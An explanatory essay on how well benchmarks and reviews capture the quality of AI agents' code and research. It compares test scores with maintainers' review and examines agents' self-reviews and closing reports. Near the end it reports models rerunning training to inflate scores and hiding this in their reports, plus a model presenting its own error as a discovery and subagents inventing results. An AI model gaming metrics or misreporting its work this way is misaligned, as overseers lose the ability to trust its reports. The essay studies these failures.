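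The proposed remedy has a similar weakness. The judge compares two answers on each of the five dimensions separately, and the answer it prefers on most of them wins. In four models with a strong preference for their own answers, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. But it could also make the measure narrower, because a quality outside the five dimensions can no longer decide the verdict directly, as it might if the judge were asked only which answer was better.

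Even completely correcting a judge's self-preference would not make it measure a missing dimension, just as correcting for long explanations did not in the earlier worked example. If the judge had written B and given its own work two extra points, removing them would only return B to a tie with A, even though A is more maintainable.

### Omissions that nobody planted

An experimenter can plant only the kinds of omission that someone has thought of, and checking the materials may narrow the range further. Before accepting a planted defect for OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues confirmed that a model could report it when shown only the relevant files. This check was sensible because a missed defect might otherwise have been impossible to find, but it also excluded any defect that the checking model could not perceive. OverclaimBench can therefore show that agents fail to find or report defects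 that a model can notice, but it provides little evidence about blind spots that models share.

Planted defects can also give false confidence about the defects that were already there. Suppose an agent finds 70% of the planted defects and 14 genuine ones. If planted and genuine defects are equally easy to find, the files contain about 20 genuine defects, six of them still unfound. But if the files also contain ten defects that the agent cannot perceive, the true number is 30 and the estimate is still 20. Planting more defects that the agent can perceive would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 30.

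A researcher could adapt Caputo and Dunning's two ratings to distinguish a quality that goes unscored from one the agent doesn't notice. The agent would rate A and B before and after learning that maintainability matters. The researcher would still have to think of maintainability first. Caputo and Dunning acknowledged a similar problem in their own study, which they said could probably be improved in ways they could not identify.

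In AgentSWE, GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the requirements, the unseen cases and the rubrics, and the researchers reviewed and revised them. The unseen cases could therefore test only what the model or the researchers had thought to include. The final score depended on what each delivered agent did and deliberately ignored the quality of its code, so a builder could earn full marks on all six unseen cases with an agent that was hard to maintain.

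## Automatic tests compared with maintainers' review of the same code

A maintainer who reviews a proposed change can object to anything in the code, including faults that no experimenter thought to plant. If maintainers reject changes that passed the tests, their reasons may point to qualities that the tests leave out. METR has compared test results with human review twice, first with its own staff as reviewers and then with maintainers.

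### METR's 2025 review of 18 tasks

In August 2025 METR took 18 tasks from two open-source projects, stdlib (JavaScript) and Hypothesis (Python). The projects' developers had already completed these tasks, in 1.3 hours on average, and written tests for their solutions. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same tasks without seeing those tests. METR discarded any attempt in which the agent had found the developers' solution online.

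About 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points) passed every test. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood. They estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to fix an attempt, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Those 26 minutes are about a third of the time the developers had spent, so the passing attempts may still have been useful, though METR calls these estimates very rough.

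| Fault | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Inadequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or incorrect documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Excluding core functionality, these percentages add up to an average of three faults per attempt in both groups. Whether the agent's code worked apparently had little to do with whether the agent had documented it, tested it properly or followed the project's format. This would put r, the correlation between correctness and the rest of quality in the earlier calculation, near zero. If the two mattered equally, even a perfect test of correctness would then correlate with overall quality at only about 0.71.

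Four passing attempts are far too few to establish this. The 75% for documentation is three attempts out of four, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 99%. The faults were also so common that the groups could not have differed much. The finding that none of the four was mergeable is similarly uncertain. If half of all test-passing changes were fit to merge, a reviewer would still reject four in a row one time in sixteen.

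Reviewers also cannot always tell whether a difference between the agent's code and the developers' is a fault. One task asked for a function that applies an operation to every element of an array. The agent's version returned the array afterwards, unlike the developers' version. The developers' tests did not check the return value, and METR could not tell from the task description which behaviour was right, so it did not count the difference against the agent.

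### Maintainers' decisions on SWE-bench Verified

For a larger study in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes that five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. METR did not say where any change came from, but the maintainers may have recognised some of the human ones or guessed from the style.

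The maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If a model's changes pass the tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers accept them on 34%, the raw gap is 26 points. Dividing 34% by 0.68 gives 50%, which narrows the gap to 10 points. The test score stays at 60% because every human-written change passes the tests.

Across the five models, the average gap was 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers accepted their work on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

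The adjustment treats maintainers' rejections of human work as noise and assumes that they never accept an unfit change by mistake. If they accepted one in ten unfit changes, a raw rate of 34% would mean that 41% of the changes were fit to merge instead of 50%, and the gap would be wider. The 68% is also uncertain because it is based on only 47 changes, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the average gap between about 16 and 30 points.

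METR also tried a looser standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human-written changes reached roughly this level, so a reviewer's taste had less influence on the result. The models still scored about half as high by this standard as they did on the automatic tests.

Tests can also be too strict, like those in OpenAI's examples that required function names the task description never mentioned. Such overly strict tests were rare in METR's sample. The maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one task.

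### Whether the gap is widening

A widening gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance rates might mean that developers were improving their models mainly on what tests measure. In METR's data, test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, but this result depends heavily on which models and projects the calculation includes. The numbers in brackets are standard errors; a figure less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

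| Sample | Average gap, in points | Yearly growth of the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Only models that led the field when released | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

Every row shows a gap well above zero, but the growth figures are much less consistent. Leaving out GPT-5 cuts the overall growth figure by more than half and doubles its standard error, and for scikit-learn the gap seems to have narrowed. METR treats the trend as weak evidence, and a line through five models would be hard to trust even if the results were consistent across projects.

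### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers' main reason for each rejection was that the change did not fix the problem, broke other code, or was of poor quality. These reasons point to two weaknesses in the tests.

Poor quality included wordy code, bad style and disregard for the project's standards. Automatic tests omit these dimensions of quality, and more tests of the code's behaviour would not reveal them.

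Failures of core functionality are different, because the tests were supposed to detect them. If a change passes but does not fix the problem, the tests measured the right dimension of quality poorly, perhaps because they tried too few inputs. Better tests could catch such failures, and often damage to other code too.

The mix of reasons differed between models in ways that a single score would not show. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more failures of core functionality among its passing changes. With Claude Opus 4, maintainers accepted hardly any more work than before, but many tasks that had previously failed the tests now had only quality faults, so the acceptance rate alone would not show most of the progress.

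GPT-5 is the clearest example of a difference the tests could not detect. The maintainers reviewed 61 of its test-passing changes, compared with 60 from Claude Opus 4 and 63 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the three models did about equally well on the tests. But METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality. The results probably understate how common quality problems were, because each rejection has only one main reason, and a change that failed to fix the problem may also have been badly written.

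### What the studies leave open

METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each agent submitted its work once and could not revise it. Human contributors usually revise a change after a reviewer comments, and the human-written changes in the study were the versions that the projects eventually merged. The study therefore measured the quality of the agents' first submissions, which matters more to someone who plans to merge agents' work unread than to someone who will send comments back. METR also thinks that better prompting would probably fix many of the quality problems.

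Some conditions favoured the agents. METR removed debugging files that the agents had left behind and told the maintainers to overlook missing tests. Other conditions made the review less realistic. The tasks were old, and the maintainers could not run their projects' usual automatic checks.

Some of the solutions may also have been in the models' training data, which OpenAI says is increasingly true of this benchmark. This is unlikely to explain the gap, because maintainers would presumably have accepted a memorized copy of the human solution about as often as they accepted the original.

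In the 2025 study, none of four passing changes was mergeable, while in the 2026 study roughly half were after the adjustment. These results are more compatible than they appear, because the human solutions averaged more than 500 changed lines in the first study and about 17 in the second, and a longer change gives a reviewer many more things to object to.

### FrontierCode

Asking maintainers to review every change by every new model would be slow and expensive. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative from the coding company Cognition, in which maintainers write down beforehand what would make them accept or reject a change, and programs and model judges apply those criteria. More than 20 open-source developers took part, each spending over 40 hours on every task they wrote.

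Some criteria are "blockers", which a change must meet before a maintainer would merge it. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. The blockers work like the minimums Anthropic set for its application builds.

The criteria cover more than whether the code works. Some limit which files an agent may alter and how many lines it may add. A model judge assesses readability and design using instructions from the maintainer. The benchmark also checks how the agent tests its own work. It runs the agent's tests on the original code, where they must fail, because a test that passes both before and after a repair is no evidence that the repair worked.

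In one task, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and wrote the remaining lines directly to the program's error output. The output is currently the same as if every line had gone through the function, so an ordinary test of the output could not detect the problem. But if someone later changed where the function sends its text, the first line of each of these warnings would go to one place and the rest to another. The task's criteria include a blocker against this.

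Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blocking criteria. It adds tasks on security and performance and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one part of the code and a parallel part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall, in points |
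|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

These five models scored within about 10 points of each other on the older version but are spread over 28 points on the newer one. SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth among the eight models Cognition lists. Some of the older scores may therefore have hidden real differences, but the new tasks are also larger, so the added criteria may not be the main cause of the wider spread.

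In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). At an even higher effort setting, the model cost more to run and scored lower. A change that fails a blocker scores zero and no change can score more than 100%, so the model must have cleared every blocker in at least 49.1% of its attempts, and probably in somewhat more. The score is not a merge rate, and it doesn't show how much agents have improved since METR's study, which used different tasks and had maintainers read the code.

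### Whether FrontierCode finds new qualities or fixes a longer list

The finished FrontierCode benchmark measures only the qualities listed in its criteria, but the people who build it can discover others while they write each task. The task's writer tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, and asks Cognition's agent Devin to look for ways to do the same. Each success exposes something the criteria omit. The writer also creates a different kind of valid solution to check whether the criteria wrongly reject it.

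This work sometimes reveals faults that the maintainers missed. During an automated audit for version 2.0, an agent found a security vulnerability in a project's own implementation. Cognition reported it to the maintainers after people had checked it. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution now differs from the project's original change. Cognition noticed thoroughness as a common theme while sorting criteria it already had.

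Once the criteria are final, nobody has to read the code. A new model loses no points for a kind of mistake that no criterion covers.

Lu and colleagues say that maintainers would approve any change that satisfies the criteria. Researchers could test this claim with METR's method. They could mix changes that passed the criteria with human-written changes, then ask maintainers who had not seen the criteria which ones they would merge and why. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting passing changes would be good candidates for criteria in the next version.

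### Scoring function and security separately

FrontierCode's single score does not show which quality a model lacks. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports separately whether code works and whether it is secure. Each of the benchmark's 150 scenarios comes from a real project with a known vulnerability and a fix. Both the vulnerable and fixed versions pass the functional tests, but only the fixed version passes the security tests, which attack the running program. The two versions are therefore like A and B in the earlier worked example.

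For each scenario, the researchers removed a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project, which gave 450 tasks. They asked an agent to write the missing code from a description of what it should do. The descriptions contain nothing about security. For instance, a request for a program that imports documents would not include a warning that a malicious archive might write files outside the intended folder.

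Six agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but code that also passed the security tests on 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of passing both. For every agent, roughly two thirds or more of the working solutions failed the security tests. The agents could build, run and test their programs, but taking more turns did not make the code more secure. Asking for more code at once made it less likely to work but no less likely to be secure.

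Security tests need to run the code, and they need to be paired with functional tests, because a program that does nothing resists every attack. Wu and colleagues had to rewrite many existing tests that only inspected the program's text, some of which would accept vulnerable code if it contained the right comments. Tools that search code for known patterns can also miss many weaknesses. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of GitHub Copilot code in which such a tool found the targeted weakness in 18% of samples and manual inspection found it in 74%.

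Wu and colleagues chose places where a vulnerability had already occurred, and favoured difficult ones, so the low scores do not mean that three quarters of all agent-written code is insecure. Code that passed withstood attacks on only one known weakness, and may have others.

The results also do not show why the agents left the weaknesses in. An agent may have missed the danger, or recognised it and done nothing because nobody had asked for secure code. Running the same tasks with an explicit request for security would help to distinguish these explanations.

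*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reports a similar pattern from an older set of 186 tasks. The best agent produced working code on 57% of tasks, and 79.3% of that working code was vulnerable. The strategies the researchers tried improved security but lowered functional correctness by 7 points. With those methods, at least, more of one quality meant less of the other, as with correctness and maintainability in the example with ten units of effort.

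Separate scores also give better evidence about change over time than METR's five models could. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models from seven families on 119 short programming tasks, with 100 answers per task from each model. In all seven families, the newest generation wrote working, secure code more often than the first. The gap between working code and secure code also narrowed in every family on at least one of the study's measures, but it did not close in any of them. So security has improved as models have become more capable, even though most coding benchmarks ignore it.

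The newest models from Google and OpenAI did worse than their predecessors on some weaknesses involving memory and integer arithmetic, even though their overall security had improved. A single security score can therefore rise while one kind of vulnerability becomes more common, so developers who need code that handles memory safely would have to check for that weakness separately after each upgrade.

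## Agents' reviews of their own work compared with experts' reviews

METR's maintainers judged code that agents had written, but nobody recorded the agents' own assessments of it. Researchers need both an agent's review and an expert's review of the same work to find out which faults the agent notices. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of review for two research papers written by agents. The agents never recommended acceptance in their self-reviews, and they identified most of the faults that the experts considered serious. The experts still firmly rejected the final papers.

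### The shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good research paper, but not the paper's methods or findings. The paper is not yet public, so the agent can't look up the answer. The agent writes its own paper, and the original authors, who have already spent months on the question, review it as they would a conference submission.

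Both original papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The Personas paper examined how the characters that language models adopt are structured and how far developers can control them. The TabPFN paper was about models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data no longer resemble the old.

Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a program that lets a model use tools and start subagents. It had six days, $3,000 of model use, a separate budget for computing hardware and full access to the web. The original authors gave these marks:

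| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

An overall mark of 2 means "Reject" and 1 means "Strong Reject". Before seeing any results, twelve of the study's coauthors gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance of a weak accept or better.

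The agents handled the engineering with almost no technical help. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The experts found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but objected to the work that followed. David Africa, who co-wrote the original Personas paper, called the experiments and methodological choices "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the TabPFN paper, complained that the agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could.

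### Faults that both the experts and the agents named

Each agent could send its paper to a subagent that saw only the finished PDF and the conference's review form, with instructions to review it like a qualified referee. Kirgis and colleagues compared the experts' main criticisms with passages from the last of these self-reviews.

| Paper | Expert's criticism | Agent's final self-review |
|---|---|---|
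| Personas | With equal capacity, the paper's approach is no better than the alternative | The paper makes a claim about measurement but no clear claim about control |
| Personas | The five main traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and are "the friendliest possible case" |
| Personas | One measure is weak and may be circular | A fixed list of words may measure topic instead of verbosity |
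| Personas | The training data are few, with little justification for their size or coverage | Training on a harmless tone and then finding no harmful actions is nearly true by definition |
| Personas | The writing is dense and heavily hedged | The paper contains "a 40-line hedged block" |
| TabPFN | A few failed attempts cannot support such a general conclusion | The failure of six hand-designed statistics does not rule out an advantage |
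| TabPFN | The work largely repeats earlier papers and covers less than they did | The method is off-the-shelf and the result mostly confirms what people expected |
| TabPFN | The paper is unclear, full of irrelevant engineering detail and poorly validated | The comparison uses the agent's own versions of rival methods, not the released code |

Five of the eight pairs match closely. The self-review's question about the word list even concerns construct validity, because a verbosity score that varies with topic has construct-irrelevant variance in Messick's sense. The other three pairs match less closely. For example, the expert and the subagent found different faults in the same choice of training data, and the subagent's complaint about rival methods is unrelated to unclear writing.

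In the TabPFN run, at least, the subagent recognised that the work was not very new, although some of the study's coauthors had expected self-reviews to focus too much on details and fail to assess novelty.

A table of this kind can make a self-review look better than it was. Each of the experts' criticisms is compared with the whole self-review, so a review with many complaints is more likely to contain a match. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agents listed the faults that the experts found most damning, such as the hand-picked and synthetic examples, among numerous minor concerns and treated them all as about equally important.

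The agents therefore noticed most of these faults but gave them too little weight at two stages. First, the subagent usually returned a "Weak Reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright, which made the papers seem closer to acceptance than they were. Then the agent that had written the paper failed to pick out the most important criticisms.

Suppose a review lists 20 faults, two of which would each prevent publication, while the other 18 take a few minutes to fix. An agent that counts them equally can fix the 18 and consider the job 90% done, even though the paper is still unpublishable. A longer and more perceptive list would not help this agent, but marking the two serious faults as blockers, as FrontierCode does for code, might help.

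### Caveats instead of better experiments

When a self-review questioned whether the research was sound, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added qualifications until they could describe the paper as "honest". The TabPFN agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, each ending in a weak reject, without changing its basic approach. It had considered six approaches and dropped them all within fourteen hours, with more than a hundred hours left. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

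A caveat can make a paper more accurate, as when "no statistic can work" becomes "these six statistics failed". But caveats don't make the result more interesting, and too many make a paper hard to read. The Personas paper received the lowest possible mark for clarity, even though the researchers had asked for a more readable rewrite. Both the expert and the subagent complained about the hedging, which the agent had probably added in response to another criticism.

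The agents sometimes did more than add caveats. After the Personas agent gave its paper 3 out of 10 in its first self-review, it ran the stronger experiments it had called for. One compared its method with a rival method on the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. The TabPFN agent noticed that a replication seemed to reverse its negative finding, checked the statistics and found an error. Both agents could act on criticism that called for a particular experiment or check, but they did much worse when the criticism implied that they should start again.

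Both agents could have started again. Each run ended with less than half of the model budget spent, and either agent could have given the question to a new subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts. However, the agents were required to produce a paper and had no way to report that they had nothing worth publishing. This may have encouraged the TabPFN agent to turn its failures into a paper about why the problem had no solution.

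Consulting outside AI reviewing tools didn't solve the problem either. The agents were told to use three. The most lenient, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, while the other two were about as critical as the agents' self-reviews. Both agents gave the favourable verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. A simpler check would have caught this fault, because a program can count pages, just as it could have listed the files that agents skipped in OverclaimBench.

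### Why two bad papers are not enough

The self-reviews correctly rejected both papers, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have done the same. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that, without a good paper for comparison, they can't tell whether the reviewing agent was judging quality at all.

The same doubt applies to the individual criticisms. Referees often complain of hand-picked examples, limited novelty and claims that go beyond the evidence, and a model that has learned to write like a referee might raise these objections against almost any paper. It could then name a fault correctly without being able to tell a paper that has the fault from one that doesn't. A good test would be to have the subagent review the original authors' papers on the same two questions. If it gave those papers a weak reject for the same reasons, its reviews would be little help in deciding which paper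 to publish. Underweighting best explains the evidence so far, but this test could overturn that explanation.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could make quick progress by using a reliable AI reviewer's verdicts as a training reward. But if adding caveats is an easier way to improve the verdict than running a better experiment, training could produce more caveats. The rubrics for medical answers had a similar effect when they rewarded added material more than sound decisions.

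The experts' marks have their own weaknesses. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have disliked a different approach. They also coauthored the evaluation. Stephan Rabanser, a member of the core team that ran the experiments, was also an author of the original TabPFN paper. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon.

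Blind review would have avoided some of these biases, but it is not very reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees assess the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they were reviewed again. The choice of reviewer could easily have decided the result for a borderline paper, but it is less likely to explain marks as low as 1 and 2 from confident reviewers who gave detailed reasons.

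The researchers repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's software for running agents. This agent found a dataset with real changes over time or place, whereas the first had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, which left little for a proper test of the best one. Its paper made no new contribution, and its self-reviews rejected the drafts. This makes it less likely that the failures were specific to one model or program. But the run still didn't produce a good paper, so it can't show whether the reviewing agent would recognise one.

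### Failures that a finished paper does not show

Reviewers can't detect some faults from a PDF alone, so Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, examined everything the agents produced along the way, including code, data and execution logs.

Researchers built 100 tasks from published papers in seven sciences. Each task gave the agent the findings of earlier research and the remaining problem, but not the paper's solution. Eight agents, each a model paired with the software that runs it, attempted every task, for a total of 800 runs averaging 92 steps. Every run ended with the agent reviewing its own report.

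Experts decided what counted as a failure by reading full records without a checklist, noting whatever went wrong, and grouping their notes until further reading turned up nothing new. They identified 45 kinds of failure, such as claiming a result that the agent's code did not produce or describing a method that the agent never used.

Reading 800 such records by hand would have taken too long, so Fei and colleagues built an agent to act as the judge. It could open the files, run the code and check the report against both. They compared this judge with Claude Opus 5, which read only the transcript in a single pass, on 50 runs that experts had labelled.

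| Judge | Share of its reported failures that experts confirmed | Share of experts' failures that it found | Agreement with experts (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading of the transcript | 70.2% | 63.5% | 0.53 |
| Agent with all the files | 85.4% | 80.7% | 0.75 |

Fei and colleagues attribute the improvement to the files. The files probably helped, but the second judge also had a structured rubric and a program that sent back superficial analyses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the files' effect. Even this judge missed about one in five of the failures that experts had found.

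The study's main conclusion is that agents lack a "metacognitive loop", by which Fei and colleagues mean the ability to check a product against the evidence, revise it when it doesn't hold up, and ask whether the whole approach was sound. An agent that states a flaw in its report but keeps its headline claim has checked its work without revising it. The agents in the shadow evaluations went further by narrowing or dropping claims that had failed, but they rarely questioned the approach.

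The conclusion that the agents lack a metacognitive loop is less secure than the list of failures, because a missing loop is largely a failure of judgement. Experts found it harder to agree about failures of judgement than about failures that leave concrete evidence, such as code that contradicts a report. Fei and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their labels for depth of thought and adaptability as less certain.

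The study also does not establish whether the failures come from the models, from the six-stage procedure that all the agents followed, or from both. Fei and colleagues attribute them to the models because the same failures occurred in all eight combinations of model and program. They describe the design as running one model in several programs, but in their own list each model runs in only one program, and six of the eight combinations use Claude Code. They did not test whether a different procedure would help.

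The study also looks at a different part of research quality. In 70 of the 100 tasks, the agent had no score to measure its progress toward an answer, and Fei and colleagues judged whether its process was rigorous and consistent, not whether it reached the published result. A careful study that produced no new knowledge might do fairly well by that standard, whereas Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper its low mark partly because it contributed so little.

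### Epoch AI's work tasks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, tested whether models could do its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, held in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee, and one attempt per task with no human help.

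The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on Epoch's rubrics on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would evaluate a human employee on the same items, and that a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely automate the task. A score of 65% fails that standard, and Epoch would have rejected each piece of work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

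A rubric taken from an employer's existing standards for human work reflects what the organisation needs from that work. But people rarely write down requirements that every competent colleague already meets, so the rubric may omit faults that only an AI is likely to commit.

In one of Epoch's examples, GPT-6 Astra designed a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A manager listing requirements for researchers might never think to include "do not report your own set-up error as a discovery". An expert who reads the work can still notice the mistake, but a score based on the list may stay the same if no item covers it.

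The percentage also doesn't show which items a model met. Hong and colleagues suspect that models did better on the easier ones. For instance, models could propose promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. A model might meet 13 of 20 items but fail every item that takes skill, and the remaining seven could then take a person longer than the first 13 would have.

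Some standards are also hard to put into words. Epoch gave the models many examples of its graphics, but Fable 5.1 still produced a chart too cluttered to communicate well. An Epoch designer given the same task made a simple one. Earlier, a small model trained on example answers seemed to pick up qualities that nobody had listed, but seeing examples in the instructions was evidently not enough for Fable 5.1 to do the same.

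The choice of tasks also affects the average. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually complete it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The 65% therefore applies to work that models could not yet do reliably, and is weak evidence of what share of all Epoch's work they could take over.

In November Epoch tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Graders scoring the work by hand gave Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre, so whether a model was good enough depended partly on whether Epoch would otherwise have used an employee or a contractor.

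Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The 17-point gap between their scores on the work suggests that the index leaves out something that matters at Epoch. In October, GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index but no better at the work. But both rounds had only 11 tasks and one attempt at each, so a few bad attempts can change a model's average a lot. Scoring 0 instead of 90 on two tasks would lower it by 16 points.

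The faults Hong found in the research tasks resemble those in the shadow evaluations. Models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

That preference does more harm than the bias in the controlled studies of self-preference, because here the model chose the worse piece. It may have favoured work that resembled its own, or applied a different standard of quality. A model that rates a chart higher for every added fact would choose a cluttered chart over a clean one, whoever made it. To separate these explanations, a researcher could give the model two charts by human designers, one cluttered and one clean. If it still chose the cluttered one, removing its bias towards its own work would not fix its judgement.

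### Where the studies conflict

Epoch's result is compatible with the shadow evaluations, in which agents kept rejecting their own papers, because a reviewer can find a paper unfit to publish and still prefer it to a better one. Epoch's models chose their own work over better human work, whereas the reviewing agents in the shadow evaluations were never given a better paper. Epoch's finding is therefore the closest available evidence on whether those agents could have recognised good research, and it suggests they might not have. But it comes from different models and different work, and a model asked to act as a strict referee may judge differently from one asked to choose between two pieces.

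The findings on honesty conflict more sharply. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. Subagents did invent or misreport results five times, but the main agent, which was told to check their work, caught every case. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes very different behaviour in another Epoch experiment. Epoch gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. It compared their results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. After adjusting for training time and excluding improper gains, Epoch credited Sol with 15% of that technique's improvement and Fable 5 with none.

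Both models had claimed more. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs so that random variation would sometimes make a useless method look good. According to their records, both recognised that this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing the reruns "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol didn't mention them in its report at all. Readers of the reports would therefore have had little or no chance of noticing the flaw.

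Differences between models cannot fully explain the conflict, because GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both studies. In the shadow evaluation, it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. In Epoch's experiment, it left out the reruns that had raised its score. One plausible reason is that Epoch's task gave it a score to beat, while the shadow evaluation repeatedly sent its paper to a reviewer who looked for unsupported claims. Differences in software and instructions could also explain the change. An agent that reports its faults to a critical reviewer may not do so when its success depends on a score.

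## Records of agents in everyday use

Epoch could find the training reruns missing from its agents' reports because it had kept records of the agents' work. Developers who use coding agents every day often leave while the agent works and read only its report when they return. SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers recorded in their own projects, contains both the agents' messages and a log of every tool the agents used. The software that runs the agents writes the log automatically, so researchers can check the messages against a record the agents did not write.

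### What closing reports mention

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 of these sessions, with 355,942 actions such as reading a file, editing it or running a command. They treated the agent's last message in each session as its closing report. A language model split the report into separate claims, and matching rules and a second model step then linked each claim to at most one action. Their main measure is

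omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to) / (all actions)

Omission averaged 0.906 over the 5,115 sessions that had both a report and a log, so the reports mentioned 9.4% of the actions on average.

Much of this follows from the reports' length. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Because a claim can match only one action, a four-claim report can refer to at most 6.8% of 59 actions, even if it is true and tells the developer everything important. "I updated all twelve forms" counts as mentioning one edit and omitting eleven. The measure also excludes earlier messages, so if a developer makes three requests in a session and the agent reports on each in turn, the first two reports don't count.

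A second measure has a similar limit. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a model only the closing report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. They scored the list with F₁, which is twice the number of correct items divided by the combined length of the list and the log. The median score was 0.143 out of 1, but even a list of four correct actions from a log of 59 would score only 8/63, or 0.13.

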